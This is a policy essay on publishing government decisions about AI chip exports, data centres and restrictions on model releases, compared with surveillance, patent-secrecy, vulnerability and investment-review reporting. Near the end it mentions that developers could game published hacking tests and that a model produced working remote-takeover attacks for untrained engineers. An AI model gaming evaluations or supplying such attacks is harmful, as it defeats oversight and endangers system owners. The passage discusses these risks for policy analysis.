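In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected this share but had not published a regulation requiring it. When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December, he wrote on social media that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America" (quoted by ArcaMax).

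The public learned a year later how the two sides had arrived at 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees at a closed hearing on 1 December 2026 that Trump had initially demanded 50%. Huang offered 15% and then accepted 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). The committees released the transcript three days later. Before the hearing, White House lawyers had sent Huang's team guidance asking him to consider how public disclosure might affect foreign policy and national security.

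The legal form of the payment matters as much as the rate. The 2018 export law bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. BIS's January rule is detailed enough to specify who may own the testing laboratory, but it does not mention the 25% payment. A separate presidential proclamation that month put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Nvidia has its chips made mostly in Taiwan, but the January rule requires testing in the United States, so chips bound for China must enter the United States first, and the tariff can be collected when they arrive.

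Huang told Congress that the same payment was a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology". A published record should cite the legal authority for the payment separately from the authority for the licence, because a company may have a good case against one but not the other. It should also record whether every seller pays the same rate. Huang said that Nvidia would comply with a rule that applied to the whole industry and came through proper procedures, and readers could reasonably judge the payment by those two criteria.

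Officials can publish the exact rate. The amount paid is more sensitive, because dividing it by 0.25 gives the company's sales. Publishing that figure would be commercially awkward but wouldn't endanger anyone, and Nvidia already tells investors roughly how large its China sales are. Officials could publish total payments every quarter and each company's payments a year later.

Government shareholdings are easier to see, at least in listed companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, at $20.47 each, mostly with money it had already promised Intel as grants. In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Intel disclosed the price, the government's promise to vote with the board on most matters, and the government's right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up control of its factories. That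 right is a condition on infrastructure because it discourages Intel from selling the factories.

Investors got these details because securities law protects shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders in 2025, so a similar stake in either would not have required such a filing. Trump has since said publicly that he has considered taking a stake in Nvidia, according to Cameron. The government, as the buyer, should have to disclose the price, the size of the stake, voting rights and any promise about factories, customers or products, whether or not the company is listed.

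### Data centres abroad and at home

The Commerce Department can be more open when it wants to announce a success. In November 2025 it said it had authorised chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It thus disclosed the buyers and the maximum quantity, information it treats as confidential for exports to China. It also mentioned strict security and reporting requirements but did not list them.

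In May 2025 the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. A record of Gulf chip approvals should include such promises, since the buyer may have made them to get the chips. The arrangement could still change. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including both Gulf states, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

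For domestic projects, the government mainly offers land and quick permits. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and later publicly invited proposals from developers. It should publish any lease too, including the developer's name, the rent, the term, the planned power capacity and who pays for new power lines. It should also disclose any condition about whose models the site may host, because that affects access long after construction.

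Environmental reviews have traditionally given neighbours much of this information. An executive order that month told agencies to find ways to exempt large data centres from lengthy reviews. Exemptions remove documents that would otherwise have to be published, so the lease notice becomes more important.

Much of governments' bargaining over data centres happens in counties and cities, where developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements first. In Arizona, Pima County supervisors voted in June 2025 to sell land for a development called Project Blue while an agreement kept them from naming the company expected to use it. Local journalists found a county memo that named Amazon Web Services. The developer wanted Tucson to annex the site so that it could use the city's water supply, but the city council voted unanimously against annexation in August.

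There is a decent argument for secrecy at the start. A landowner who knows that Amazon is the buyer will raise the price, and a company comparing ten counties doesn't want its competitors to know where it is looking. Neither reason justifies withholding the details from residents when their representatives vote. State law could end confidentiality at least 30 days before a vote for the company's name, its expected power and water use, and any tax breaks, while still protecting the building's security plans.

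### Whether using a model in the cloud is an export

The June order against Anthropic left it unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The same question arises when a foreign customer rents chips in a data centre abroad. It is also unclear what the order controlled. Mayer Brown notes that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time the department had controlled a model instead of its weights or source code.

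The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clearer power over remote access. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, arguing that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

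The Remote Access Security Act mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in a third country because they can't buy them. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for this purpose. Authority over infrastructure might not cover a customer who rents no chips and only sends questions to a hosted model. The House version covers remote access to controlled items more generally, but officials would still have to show that a model is a controlled item.

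BIS acted on rented chips without waiting for Congress. Its November rule attaches the licence requirement to the hardware, which avoids the question of whether remote access is an export. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each. Sites that work together over a network count as one.

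Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule removes the separate entry for model weights from the export control list. That leaves the legal status of a hosted model no clearer than it was in June. Renting chips is also hard to distinguish from using a model, because a customer who prompts a hosted model is using the chips it runs on.

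The January rule on H200s contains another hosting condition that has had little attention. If the Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the seller must verify that, unless BIS agrees, the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named on the licence. Read literally, the condition would prevent a company that trained a model on those chips from publishing its weights without American permission. BIS may not have meant to regulate open models, but a chip licence with this condition is also a decision about the release of future models, and the public record should describe it as one.

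The record should also identify who made the decision, because naming only the agency that signed it can point readers to the wrong office. When BIS announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This surprised a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

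### The fields to publish

An infrastructure notice needs a few fields that a notice about a model's launch does not.

| Field | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Parties | Seller or developer, buyer, the buyer's ultimate parent and where it has its headquarters |
| Quantity or capacity | Type of chip; numbers requested, approved and delivered, in bands; for a data centre, planned power in bands |
| Price and equity terms | Exact rate of any revenue share or tariff; size and price of any shareholding; rent, tax breaks and promised investments |
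| Security conditions | The kind of protection required and who checks it |
| Hosting restrictions | Countries or customers that may not use the equipment, and limits on moving models trained on it |
| Legal basis | The provision behind the approval and, separately, the one behind any payment |
| Decision | The office that signed, any office that directed it, and the dates of application and decision |

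Legal requirements often depend on where a company's parent is headquartered. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even where the bureau was not enforcing the requirement for the destination country. A disclosure that gave only the destination, such as Malaysia, would leave out a fact readers need to tell whether such a sale required a licence.

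Reporting chip quantities in bands protects some commercial information but makes totals vague. If officials used a band of 50,000 to 99,999 chips, AMD's four reported approvals of 75,000 each would all fall into it, and a reader adding them up would know only that the total was between 200,000 and 399,996. BIS should publish the exact total for each country every quarter. Where a country has only one or two buyers, BIS can publish a combined total for several countries.

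### Security risks and mere embarrassment

A fact about a data centre should count as sensitive only if it would help someone break in, steal equipment or get round a check more than the information they could already find. Companies and officials tend to describe everything about a data centre as sensitive, which is too broad.

A public notice should not include a data centre's site plan, the positions of its guards and cameras, the design of its internal network or its connections to backup power. It should also leave out the exact rules that a cloud company uses to spot disguised Chinese customers. Shipment dates and routes need protection too, because thieves could target a truck carrying several thousand H200 chips.

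Neighbours and anyone with satellite pictures can see a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, so publishing its county and a range for its power use gives an attacker very little. An attacker would learn more from a list of which building holds which customer's models.

The remaining facts include the buyer's name, the revenue share, how much officials cut from an application and which office overruled another. Most of these are awkward for someone, but the comparisons they allow are a reason to publish them. Nvidia might prefer its customers not to know that Tencent had asked for 445,000 chips and received permission for 75,000, and a county might prefer residents not to compare its tax break with a neighbouring county's.

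Some facts are harder to classify. A failed end-use check may embarrass the buyer, but announcing it immediately could warn a smuggler whom officials are still investigating. The 2025 law sensibly excludes information that could jeopardise an ongoing investigation, and a public notice could do the same, with a review every six months. Mast's committee was less cautious when it described some companies named on Nvidia's applications as possible smuggling fronts. A public accusation can badly damage a firm that has done nothing wrong, so a register should record the results of checks, not suspicions.

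Naming buyers might also cause diplomatic problems. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, and a Chinese company may not want its government to read about its order in an American register, so American sellers could lose some business. But the Chinese authorities would soon learn of the order anyway, since they decide which chips may enter the country.

### One licence from application to public record

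Suppose an American company applies on 2 March to sell 80,000 H200-class chips to a Chinese cloud provider owned by a larger retail group. The company has already sold 400,000 of these chips to customers in the United States and 150,000 to customers in China.

Under the January rule, the total processing power that a company exports to China for a given product can be at most half of what it has sold in the United States. The chips here are all identical, so the limit can be applied to the number of chips. The seller has sold 400,000 in the United States, so it can export up to 200,000 to China. It has already exported 150,000, and the new order of 80,000 would bring the total to 230,000, or 57.5% of American sales. The seller therefore cuts its request to 45,000, which brings the total to 195,000, or 48.75%.

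The seller certifies that the order won't delay any American customer or take factory capacity from them. The seller also describes the buyer's physical security and customer screening procedures, and lists 12 companies that will rent the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment. BIS and the other reviewing agencies approve the licence on 20 May. At an invented price of $30,000 a chip, the order is worth $1.35 billion, 25% of which is $337.5 million.

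| Item | In the licence file | In the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Seller, buyer, parent and contact details | Seller, buyer and parent by name; headquarters in China |
| Requested | 80,000, then 45,000 | 50,000–99,999, then 25,000–49,999 |
| Approved | 45,000 | 25,000–49,999 |
| Delivered by 31 December | 6,000, with dates and routes | Under 10,000 |
| Payment | 25%; $337.5 million if all the chips ship | 25%, with the legal authority for charging it |
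| Half-of-home-sales limit | 48.75% | Met, after the seller reduced its request |
| Security | Floor plans, guards, access controls | Physical security and customer screening required; who inspects them |
| Testing | Laboratory's name, address and results | Laboratory's name; whether the chips passed |
| Remote users | 12 names | 12 companies, by country of headquarters |
| Trained models | Full text of the condition | No transfer of weights to unlisted users without BIS approval |
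| Decision | Agencies' advice and internal messages | Approved by BIS on 20 May, 79 days after the application |

BIS would publish the entry soon after the approval and update its record of deliveries every quarter. The entry would name the laboratory so that others can check that it has no stake in the sale, but would omit its address because valuable chips pass through it.

Officials have to consider the entries together as well as one at a time. If the record gave the limit as "45–50%" instead of "met", and a quarterly total showed that 195,000 chips had been approved for or sold to China, a competitor could work out that the seller's American sales were between 390,000 and about 433,000 chips. If the record gave the exact payment of $337.5 million, the competitor could use the band for the quantity to calculate a price between about $27,000 and $54,000 a chip. That range is probably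 too wide to be useful, but narrower bands would shrink it.

Lutnick could publish this record under existing law by finding that its release was in the national interest, but his successor could stop publishing it. To make publication routine, Congress would have to amend section 1761(h) to exempt the fields in the right-hand column from the confidentiality rule.

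## What existing reporting schemes disclose, and how well they work

Governments make several kinds of security decision in private and report them only in part. They decide on chip licences, order surveillance, restrict foreign takeovers, keep patents secret and hold back software flaws for their own hackers. Most of the reporting rules for these decisions have been in force for years, so it is possible to see what the public learns from them.

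### Surveillance counts

The FBI can demand customer records from phone, internet and financial companies with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and usually comes with an order not to disclose it. For wiretaps and some other surveillance, the government applies to a secret court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published annual counts of how often the government uses these powers since 2014, and Congress has since made many of those counts mandatory.

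Section 702 allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 349,823 targets under it in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 national security letters each year from 2023 to 2025. ODNI also explains its counting rules. For example, a letter asking one company about three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests.

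The number of orders is a poor guide to how many people they affect. In 2025 the secret court issued three orders for business records, down from eight the year before, but investigators collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers under them, up from 63,260. An annual count of AI interventions would have the same weakness, because it would count the June order that took Fable away from every user the same as a request to drop a single bank from an access list.

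One event can also distort a total. The NSA revealed 24,487 American identities to other agencies on request in 2025, up from 12,873. ODNI attributes the increase to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers. Without that explanation, readers might have suspected a change of policy. Totals for AI would need such explanations even more, because there are so few cases.

### Reporting bands and the Twitter case

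Companies that receive national security demands for user data can't publish exactly how many they receive. In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of NSA surveillance, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to do so. They dropped the case in January 2014, when the Justice Department agreed to let them publish ranges.

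Congress put a version of that deal into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. A company can report national security letters and several kinds of surveillance order separately, twice a year, in bands of 1,000. If it combines them all into one annual total, it can use bands of 100 but must wait at least a year to publish it. Two intermediate options use bands of 500 and 250. All the bands start at zero, so a company that reports "0–99" may have received no letters or orders.

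Twitter sued the government in October 2014 for not letting it publish exact figures or say that it had received no orders of certain kinds. In March 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland*. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

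The court's reasoning makes sense for surveillance, because a spy could move to a company that reports no orders. It is much weaker for restrictions on AI releases, because the developer already knows about the restriction and customers often notice that a model is missing. A foreign government might infer that the model is dangerous, but reporting orders in bands would not prevent that inference once the model has disappeared.

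Bands would also hide nearly all the useful information, because a developer that received two requests in a year and one that received 60 would both report "0–99". Small totals need other protection, such as merging categories or delaying publication.

The 2015 law has another rule that would work badly for AI. A company that uses one of the more detailed reporting options must wait 540 days before counting the first order about a new product. With a similar rule for AI, a developer that received its first order about a new model in June 2026 could not count it until December 2027, when customers would probably be using a later model.

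### Secret patents

The US government can also issue a secrecy order, which bars an inventor from revealing an invention while the order lasts. The Patent Office must issue the order and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, collects the Patent Office's figures.

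| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

New invention secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113. The number that the Pentagon issued because an invention was classified rose from 8 to 94. Readers can't tell from the figures why these increases happened. When the Federation of American Scientists looked at the 2018 figures, the agencies' then-current criteria were also unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which technologies the orders covered. In some years, even the totals became public only because someone filed a freedom of information request.

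Each order lasts a year unless the agency renews it. Agencies nearly always renew them. In 2024 they rescinded 40 of more than 6,000 orders. An expiry date on an AI restriction could also become a formality unless officials had to publish a reason for each renewal.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped fund (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), and those inventors may not mind much. An AI developer is more like a private inventor with no government support. Officials imposed 25 "John Doe" orders on such inventors in 2023 and none in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought these orders might violate the First Amendment but found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court. An inventor who can't describe the invention will struggle to find allies for a lawsuit.

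### Software flaws that the government keeps

When a US agency discovers a flaw in software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010. Under the original charter, the agency sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to object. If they can't agree, a board of agency representatives votes. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do it. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaws it has decided to keep secret.

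The U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing a security flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The process resembles a review of a dangerous AI model, because officials weigh the value of a secret against the harm to people who don't know about it.

The public can't tell whether officials follow that preference. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten that the board had previously decided to keep, but it doesn't give the number they kept that year. Officials had earlier claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. The 39 disclosures are consistent with a 90% rate, with about four flaws kept, but also with a 50% rate, with 39 kept.

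Congress also required ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the manufacturers had fixed. ODNI answered that the number was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. A law that requires officials to publish a statistic therefore also needs to require them to collect the data.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that ODNI was supposed to produce public appendices going back to 2018, but only the 2023 one was available, and Senator Ron Wyden had published it. It also reports that flaws an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, are exempt from review. An AI reporting rule with the same exemption would miss a lot, because developers also give the government access to their models under nondisclosure terms.

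The process barely existed for its first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and not in the way the charter required. The charter was secret, so outsiders could not complain. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the process must change because AI is about to uncover far more flaws.

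### Foreign takeovers in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, it must keep the information companies give it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Congress receives a list of the cases with basic information about each party. The public gets an unclassified, anonymised version, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026).

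In 2025 CFIUS received 207 full notices and 140 shorter declarations. It investigated 114 of the notices and adopted security conditions for 25. The president issued decisions on two of the deals, and the law requires him to announce such decisions. Companies abandoned another seven deals after the committee either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions they refused to accept. The committee doesn't publicly name those seven deals, although its objections ended them just as a presidential order would have.

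As a model for AI, CFIUS reporting is weakest on cases where companies give way before anyone issues an order, which AI companies also tend to do. CFIUS at least counts these cases, while nobody publishes how many AI releases developers have changed or abandoned after talking to officials.

CFIUS also publishes the kinds of conditions it has imposed, such as keeping certain facilities in the United States, appointing security officers whom the government approves, and guaranteeing supplies to federal agencies. Companies planning a deal can see what officials might ask for without learning which companies agreed to which conditions. A reporting scheme for AI could do the same with conditions that are too sensitive to link to a named model.

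CFIUS's timing figures do not fully show how long reviews take. CFIUS says it cleared 67% of transactions within the 30-day period for declarations or the first 45-day period for notices. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) points out that this calculation excludes days when the clock was stopped, and government shutdowns stopped it for more than 120 days in total. Companies also withdrew and refiled 25% of notices, up from 18% in 2023, often to get more time to negotiate.

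An AI review with a 30-day limit could run much longer in the same way if the developer withdrew and resubmitted its model. Statistics on AI reviews should therefore give the calendar days from the first submission to the final decision and show any pauses separately.

Refiling also inflates the totals, because CFIUS counts the same deal again. This is probably why Chinese investors filed the most notices but did not have the most separate transactions, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

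Anonymity works fairly well when there are hundreds of ordinary deals, but it does very little to hide a famous one. The 2025 report mentions an agreement that followed a new review of a transaction filed in 2024 and prohibited by presidential order in 2025. It doesn't name the companies, but anyone who followed the news will recognise Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. An anonymised entry about a leading AI model would be just as easy to identify, and it would still leave out facts that readers need.

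### Named orders in Britain

Britain publishes the names of the parties when it blocks an acquisition or attaches conditions to one under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Ministers impose these measures through a final order, and section 29 of the Act requires them to publish a notice summarising the order, its effect and the reasons for it. They can leave out information that would harm commercial interests or national security.

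The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) is a running collection, last updated in April 2026. It includes notices on the American company IonQ's purchase of the quantum computing firm Oxford Ionics and the Indian group Bharti's purchase of 24.5% of BT. Officials also publish notices when they vary or revoke an order, so readers can follow a case after the first announcement.

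In November 2022, UK ministers ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh semiconductor factory. The notice gave only brief reasons, mainly the risk of losing know-how if the site resumed making a particular type of advanced chip, but they let Nexperia and everyone else see the government's concern and dispute it.

Even when a notice names the companies in a deal, it can be hard to tell who they are. When the American chipmaker Vishay bought the factory, the new notice described the deal as the "Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc", which named the factory's holding company and a Vishay subsidiary. As with chip licences, the record should include the parent companies.

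The UK's National Security and Investment Act also requires an annual report. The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The law firm Bristows says officials reviewed 1,220 and called in 54 for a closer look, along with six deals that nobody had notified. Final orders fell from 17 to nine, and only one blocked a deal outright, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

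These figures include the denominators missing from the American report on software flaws, so readers can see that officials looked closely at about one notified deal in 23 and intervened in far fewer. Officials have also published more than the law requires. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* annual report for 2023–24 added the average time it took to issue a final order.

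Publishing names doesn't seem to have deterred companies from notifying the government, although most have no choice, since 1,135 of the latest notifications were mandatory. The more serious limitation is that the government doesn't have to publish anything about an individual deal before it makes a final order. If a company drops a deal because an official seems hostile, the government may never publish a notice about it.

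### Apple and the secret British order

Britain has been much less open about orders to technology companies. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, and the law forbids the company to reveal the notice without a minister's permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one the previous month. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, a feature that stores the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the backups even under a court order.

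Apple withdrew the feature for British users and challenged the government's powers at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. The government asked the tribunal to keep secret even the existence of the case, what it was about and who was involved. On 5 March it also asked the judges not to list the hearing publicly. They refused, calling an entirely secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step".

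The hearing on 14 March took place in private because admitting reporters would have revealed what the government wanted to hide. The BBC, nine other media organisations and several campaign groups sent written arguments instead. A lawyer the tribunal had appointed to assist it presented their side.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's request in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), published on 7 April. The tribunal said it had to accept the government's assessment of the danger unless that assessment was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, which is a hard test for the government's opponents to meet. The disagreement at the hearing was over the conclusion that publication would cause harm, and nobody disputed the facts in the Home Office's evidence.

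The public judgment lists what was already known. Newspapers around the world had covered the story, and the US director of national intelligence had discussed it in a published letter and President Trump in an interview. But the judges put their reasons in a private judgment and took care not to confirm that the notice existed.

The government later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to the tribunal (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). Officials continued to neither confirm nor deny that there was a notice until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment of 19 November, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The judges then stated that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They observed that "anyone with even a passing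 interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The notice's contents are still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says that the tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and will probably do so in the first half of 2027.

Officials have a reason to refuse to comment even on an accurate story. If they deny false reports, people can infer that the ones they don't deny are true, so the policy works only if they apply it every time. Refusing to comment may protect an investigation whose target is unsure whether anyone is watching. It would have protected very little in the case of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had publicly confirmed the government's request and customers could see that they didn't have the model.

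### Public thresholds and private assessments

De Mooy offers export rules, which combine public limits with classified assessments, as a precedent for AI. These rules have been in use long enough to judge how well that combination works.

Encryption controls depend mainly on key length. US rules treat common forms of encryption as controlled technology if their keys are longer than 56 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. An exporter can check the key length in a few minutes without knowing which codes the NSA can break or which foreign targets use them.

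A published threshold can still reveal what a government can or cannot do. In the 1990s the US government readily allowed exports of encryption products with 40-bit keys, and many cryptographers took this as a sign that the NSA could break that encryption. A published threshold for AI hacking skills might similarly suggest which attacks officials could not yet stop.

Thresholds also go out of date. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. The following year Apple advertised its new Power Mac as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under export limits meant for much larger machines. Officials raised the computer limits several times around 2000.

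Manufacturers design products around published limits too. The October 2022 controls covered AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections, which it could sell to China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed threshold, and the A800 needed a licence. The gap was open for a year, but because the limits were public, everyone could see it and outside experts could tell officials how to close it.

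A threshold determines only when companies need permission. Officials still decide in private who gets a licence, so publishing a threshold for AI models would not remove the need for notices about individual decisions.

### China's lists and the EU's confidentiality rules

China already publishes decisions about named AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have done so. Each entry gives the service, the company, its location, a filing number and a date. By the end of 2024 the lists included 302 services, 238 of them added that year. Local offices had registered another 105 applications.

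A Chinese business can check the official lists to see whether a service has been approved, which an American business can't do for models reviewed under Executive Order 14409. But the lists leave out services that officials refused, services still awaiting a decision, and any changes companies had to make. They also omit application dates, so readers can't calculate how long approval took.

China has also published pass marks. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must write at least 2,000 questions to test a model. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Companies know the pass marks without seeing any questions regulators might ask in their own tests.

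Many of those tests concern political speech, and the standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". Publishing the criteria makes the censorship easier to see but does nothing to limit it. A disclosure system for AI releases can similarly show that officials are using a bad test, but people will still need another way to change it.

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer whose model reaches the Act's computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and Article 78 requires officials to protect source code, other confidential business information, national security interests and investigations.

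This division sensibly lets the public learn which models face the strictest rules while regulators keep the technical files. But some high-risk systems used for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the EU's register that only authorities can read. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it creates no general duty for governments to report what they privately ask developers to do. If a European security agency asked a company to delay a model, the Act would not require public notice of the request.

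### What carries over to AI releases

Suppose that governments had applied each of these rules to the two American cases of June 2026.

| Reporting rule | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| US surveillance statistics | One order in an annual total | Nothing, because there was no legal order |
| Company reporting bands | "0–99", at least a year later | Nothing |
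| US invention secrecy | One order in an annual total | Nothing |
| US software flaws | One more model in the total released, after the restriction ended | The same |
| CFIUS | An unnamed case with conditions | An unnamed case, if officials opened a formal review |
| UK investment orders | A named notice with a summary of reasons, and another when the order ended | Nothing |
| China's lists | The models' names and approval date | The model's name and approval date |
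| EU list of models | The models' names, but not the order | The model's name, but not the request |

The British investment notices are the best starting point. Britain has recently issued between nine and 17 final orders a year, few enough to write a separate notice for each, and the number of AI interventions is probably not much larger. The notices would mainly need to cover requests as well as orders, because otherwise the GPT-5.6 column would stay almost empty.

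The annual totals that De Mooy proposes would still be a useful check on the notices. They should also count the models that developers withdrew, and officials should define each category before the year begins. The law should also make one office responsible for collecting the data. If each agency reported only what it happened to record, some answers would be "unknown", as they were in the vulnerability reports.

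Reports of government influence over model releases should name the developer by default. A surveillance report can keep a company anonymous because it covers thousands of orders, but only a handful of developers make frontier models. If officials reported "a delay to one American model in June", most readers would guess which model they meant, and some would guess wrong. A developer that had received no request might then have to deny receiving one.

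The Apple case shows that claims of secrecy also need an independent judge, but the tribunal's process would be too slow for AI. More than 19 months passed between its first judgment, in April 2025, and the one confirming the notice to Apple, and a model may be obsolete by then. A faster rule would require officials to publish the basic notice within a few days of the developer or another official confirming the intervention, unless they persuaded a judge that publishing the notice would cause further harm.

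That rule should not cover stories based only on unnamed sources, because a foreign intelligence service can learn from an official confirmation that a leak was accurate. In those cases the judge should first ask what a reader could learn from the notice that they couldn't already see for themselves.

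## Separating what must stay secret from what can be published

A full record of a restriction on an AI model might contain both the name of the office that imposed it and a working method for breaking into a water company. Officials can safely publish the name but should probably never publish the method, so they need a way to separate the two.

### The case for secrecy

The government gave its formal reasons for withholding records on 30 October 2026, in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The records included the seven-page framework for reviewing covered models and 28 messages identifying trusted partners to AI labs. Officials wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that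 they could not separate out any part for release. They had drawn the partner lists from confidential customer lists, which developers might stop sending if the government published them.

Defenders of the secrecy have also said the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal. A Semafor column adds that early access gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway.

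Published hacking tests could help developers game a threshold, and they could also show a foreign lab which abilities American intelligence finds most dangerous. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it, and outside critics could probably improve the government's tests too. But unlike a good cipher, which stays strong after people have read its design, a test question loses most of its value once a developer has trained on it.

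A restriction can also reveal that a model has a dangerous capability. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, the head of its red team said that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Any intelligence service that read this knew which model was worth stealing. Anthropic chose to announce this, but a compulsory notice about an unreleased model could reveal as much against the developer's wishes. VandeHei reports that some in US intelligence feared China could steal the labs' work on encryption.

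The government's findings may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. A hint about an unpatched flaw may be enough for an attacker with a capable model to exploit it. Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways of taking over computers remotely and had a working attack by the next morning.

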